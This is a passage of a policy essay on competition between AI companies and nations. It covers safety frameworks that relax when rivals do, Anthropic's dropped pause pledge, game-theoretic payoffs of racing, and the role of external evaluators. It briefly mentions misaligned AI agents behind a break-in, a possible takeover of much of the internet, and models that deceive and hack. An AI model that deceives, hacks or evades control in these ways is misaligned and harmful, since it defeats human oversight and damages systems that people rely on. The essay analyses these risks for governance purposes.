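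An overseer could make the race between AI companies more or less dangerous. When METR publishes how fast Anthropic is improving, rivals learn more about how far behind they are, which makes a disaster more likely in most versions of the race model. This modestly supports Anthropic's redactions. An overseer that confirmed how careful each company was, without revealing how capable its AI was, could help the companies agree to take more care.

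### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The leading companies' own safety rules make allowances for competition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without "comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

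Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer. It warned that the company's adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. An auditor could check whether OpenAI had followed its steps, but would struggle to show that Google DeepMind had broken such a loosely worded rule.

Both clauses have a reasonable purpose, which is to spare a company the expense of a precaution that protects nobody because a rival has already released a model with the same danger. But if each company may relax its rules when another does, one careless release could lead them all to do so. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival slows this decline but doesn't stop it, since each company could keep its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the company below it.

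Anthropic used to have a firmer rule about when to pause. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out safeguards for each level of dangerous ability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

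On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause dangerous AI development with a more flexible policy. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*), and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

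In place of the old commitment, Anthropic promised public roadmaps and regular risk reports. These give outsiders something to check, as METR did with the August report, but a promise to publish risks is much weaker than a promise to stop because of them. A board member defended the flexibility as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up because he knew he would be tempted later, and a company that expects commercial temptation might want a binding commitment for the same reason.

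People disagree about how much Anthropic had promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant conceded that an early description of such commitments was not explicit about a company pausing alone. But the description did include a promise to delay "if needed", and the participant thought it would be odd to read in an unstated exception for when others weren't delaying. That seems right, since most readers of a promise to pause would not have guessed that it depended on what OpenAI was doing.

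Anthropic's reason works best as an argument against a long pause. A company that stopped for two years would probably lose its customers and its influence, but one that stopped for two weeks to repair a safeguard would not. Every rival could also give the same reason. OpenAI, for example, could say that Anthropic is blazing ahead. The companies could escape this if each promised to pause on the condition that the others do. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Such conditional promises require someone whom all the companies trust to check whether the condition has been met.

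### Amodei's case for slowing down together

By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that AI was advancing too fast. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that development could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. Second, the Hugging Face break-in made him fear that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

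In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Studying the alignment of those early models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and hack, so researchers can learn directly from what goes wrong. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

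Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because agreements between rivals to hold back their products can violate competition law.

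Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the proposal, but David Sacks, Trump's adviser, was less impressed. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he told the AI leaders they could avoid superintelligence simply by agreeing among themselves not to create it. Sacks is right that each company can slow its own work without permission. But in the five-company example, a company that holds back alone ends up at −8 instead of −6, so his advice doesn't resolve the companies' dilemma. His argument would be stronger if the government offered to approve and enforce an agreement.

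Karpf objects that the essay leaves too much of the decision to the industry. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and concludes that public rules should change those incentives. Amodei moved some way toward this in November, when he proposed legislation to require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and to set speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

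Many people thought this fell well short of what Anthropic's own warnings warranted. On 18 November 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February change on pausing. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The center's newsletter *AISN #86* (November 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

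Some signers want AI to develop faster, so the signatures don't show agreement on what Anthropic should do instead. Racing while asking everyone to slow down isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would do both. But a company that only wanted to win would have reason to say the same things, so Anthropic's words are weak evidence of its sincerity. Actions against its own interests are better evidence, and it counts in Anthropic's favor that it gave METR enough access to embarrass the company. METR then found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is hard to reconcile with slowing down.

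### The argument from national advantage

The argument from national advantage is that a lead in AI matters for a country's security, and that delay would hand the lead to a rival, which for the United States means China. This argument doesn't depend on any company being careful, so someone who distrusts every AI company could still accept it.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose racing but give an example of the reasoning behind it. Suppose the United States could build *superintelligence*, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, with a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds it and either loses control or gains a decisive military advantage. A government that cares only about its own country's survival and considers all these outcomes equally bad would build, because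 10% is less than 20%. An agreement that cut the 20% risk to 5% would reverse the decision.

The Trump administration has embraced the argument. According to Basu, the president increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Asked on 13 September whether the industry should slow down, Trump said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but warned that losing the edge over China would be a national security threat. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that two weeks later Trump said of people who wanted to slow AI down, "what they wanna do is stop our progress".

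The size of the American lead over China depends on whether one measures chips or models. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was several years behind in its ability to make frontier chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He argued that these years would be critical and that selling China advanced chips would be a mistake. The best Chinese models with downloadable weights, however, were only some months behind the strongest American models by late 2026.

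Chinese models were also ahead of some American ones. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026) reported that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

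Some American companies use Chinese AI models, which are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. A report on 20 November by the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor among these companies. The chairs considered the use of Chinese models a security risk and wanted to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026).

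This supports one part of the competitive argument. If American companies withdrew their products, many customers could switch to Chinese ones, so someone would deploy anyway. But these businesses chose models that were months behind the best American ones, apparently because they were cheaper and good enough. Releasing the next frontier model a month earlier would do little to win them back, though lower prices or better American open models might.

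### Whether a faster release makes a country safer

Even if the country's lead in AI is vital, defending the country doesn't require selling a new model to the public right away, since officials could use it for months before ordinary customers did. The best reply is that sales pay for the research and computing that keep the country ahead. This is a reason to let companies sell their models eventually, but a much weaker reason to skip an evaluation, because an evaluation would delay most of the revenue, not eliminate it.

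Suppose the United States leads by six months and an evaluation takes one month. Even if the evaluation delayed all American research for that month, five months of the lead would remain. Repeating the delay for every new model would eventually use up the lead, but researchers can work on the next model while outsiders test the current one, so the actual delay should be shorter. A public release can also help foreign rivals, who can study the model and train their own on its answers.

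The case for racing usually assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that this same assumption makes racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to be at another country's mercy has a strong reason to interfere with that country's superintelligence project before it is finished, perhaps by sabotage or by attacking data centers. Governments that could not prevent the project might instead steal the results, and the leader's work would then also arm its rival.

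A superintelligence would also be hardest to control if its abilities grew suddenly. An advantage that grew gradually would give other countries time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive one probably requires very rapid progress. But rapid progress leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and a race encourages governments to move researchers from that work to building more capable systems. Even if a country won the race and kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it would have power over their own country too, which could end the democracy that the project was meant to protect.

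An arms race can make existing quarrels more dangerous, even though nuclear powers have strong reasons to avoid fighting each other and the timing of an attack is hard to predict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

People who make the national argument can avoid most of this by dropping the assumption of decisive advantage, since rivals have reason to do something desperate if a few months' lead would decide who rules the world. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more ordinary goal of staying ahead in technology. But dropping the assumption also weakens the argument for haste, because a country can wait for an audit if a few months' lead would only make its economy somewhat stronger.

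### Whether China would slow down too

Chinese officials have also expressed alarm about AI. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted limits (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the two disagreed again in Shenzhen in November. That month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

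China has a self-interested reason to call for restraint, since a country that is behind gains if the leader slows down. American officials are right not to take the speeches as proof, but the speeches make it harder to claim that China would never discuss limits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed at the September summit to set up a channel on AI safety, which Amodei describes as a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline could help avoid a misunderstanding after an accident, but it doesn't commit either country to preventing accidents.

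Katzke and Futerman argue that countries face a *trust dilemma*, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if it believed the other would do the same, and races only out of fear that the other is racing. They illustrate it with these payoffs to one country:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The country races | 2 | 1 |

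Call the chance that the rival holds back *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if

10*p* > 1 + *p*, which gives *p* > 1/9

The country would need to be only about 11% confident that its rival would keep to an agreement, so Katzke and Futerman think that checks on the agreement could work even if they were far from perfect.

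The result depends on the payoffs, which are only illustrative. If being left behind were worth −10 instead of 0, making it as bad as mutual restraint is good, the country would need to be 58% confident that its rival would hold back. If mutual restraint were worth less than 2, racing would always be better and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. People therefore disagree about racing largely because they disagree about how bad a race would be. Someone who expects superintelligence to be easy to control will find Trump's position much more reasonable than someone who doesn't.

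*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until people can build it safely. In the model, a country that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Suppose the country is certain to finish first, a safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. Racing is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C* on average, which is worse than gaining nothing if a catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

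The stability of a pause also depends on how far apart the two countries are. A race is most likely when they are almost level, because a little corner-cutting could then decide the winner. A country with a large lead can pause more safely. If the United States leads "by a lot", as Trump says, it has more room for caution than he suggests. But the country behind could use the pause to catch up. Roussel and colleagues found conditions in which this happens, and they concede that the room for a stable pause currently appears limited.

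Katzke and Futerman draw on research that found arms control agreements often fail when the inspections needed to catch cheating would also expose military secrets. Inspections work best when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and few civilians use it. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet these conditions because it would need enormous data centers that satellites could see. Auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could provide further evidence.

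That seems too optimistic for the race in 2026. The companies nearest to superintelligence were also selling AI to more than a billion people, and satellite images can't show whether a data center is training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would probably need something like an AAL-4 audit, which is far beyond current practice. Embedded evaluators could start developing the methods now, while the only secrets at stake belong to companies.

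### What a private overseer should judge

An overseer should first report absolute risk, meaning how likely the system is to cause serious harm and how bad that harm could be, regardless of what other companies are doing. Marginal risk depends on a prediction about rivals, which an evaluator working inside one company is badly placed to make. The company could supply the prediction, but it has an interest in describing its rivals as reckless and close behind.

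Marginal risk can still be useful as a separate finding. If a company argues that a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, an evaluator can sometimes check. METR could run the same test on a downloadable Chinese model and on the new American one. If the downloadable model does equally well, the result supports the company's argument. If the company only predicts that a rival will catch up in six months, the evaluator should report that as a prediction rather than as a fact.

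An auditor could also check whether a company followed its own rules before relaxing a safeguard because of competition. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, the auditor could ask for the evidence that a rival's safeguards were weaker and the assessment that relaxing OpenAI's safeguards would not meaningfully increase the danger. It would be an important finding if the company had written the assessment after making the decision, and the auditor could establish this without predicting what any rival would do.

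Someone also has to add up the risks across companies. In the five-company example, even an excellent evaluator working at one company would see at most 2 of the 10 points. METR's report on several companies' internal models comes closest to a wider view, but each company chose whether to take part and what METR could disclose. A government that required comparable reports from every frontier company could estimate the total much better.

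The government should also decide how much total risk to accept. An evaluator can estimate how long a test would delay a launch, but it has no special expertise in judging whether that delay would make a war more likely, and nobody elected it to make the choice. A company shouldn't make that choice for the country either, especially when its answer favors an earlier launch. The United States showed that it can stop a deployment when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. If officials decide that staying ahead of China is worth a 10-point risk, the public should be able to find out that the risk is that large.
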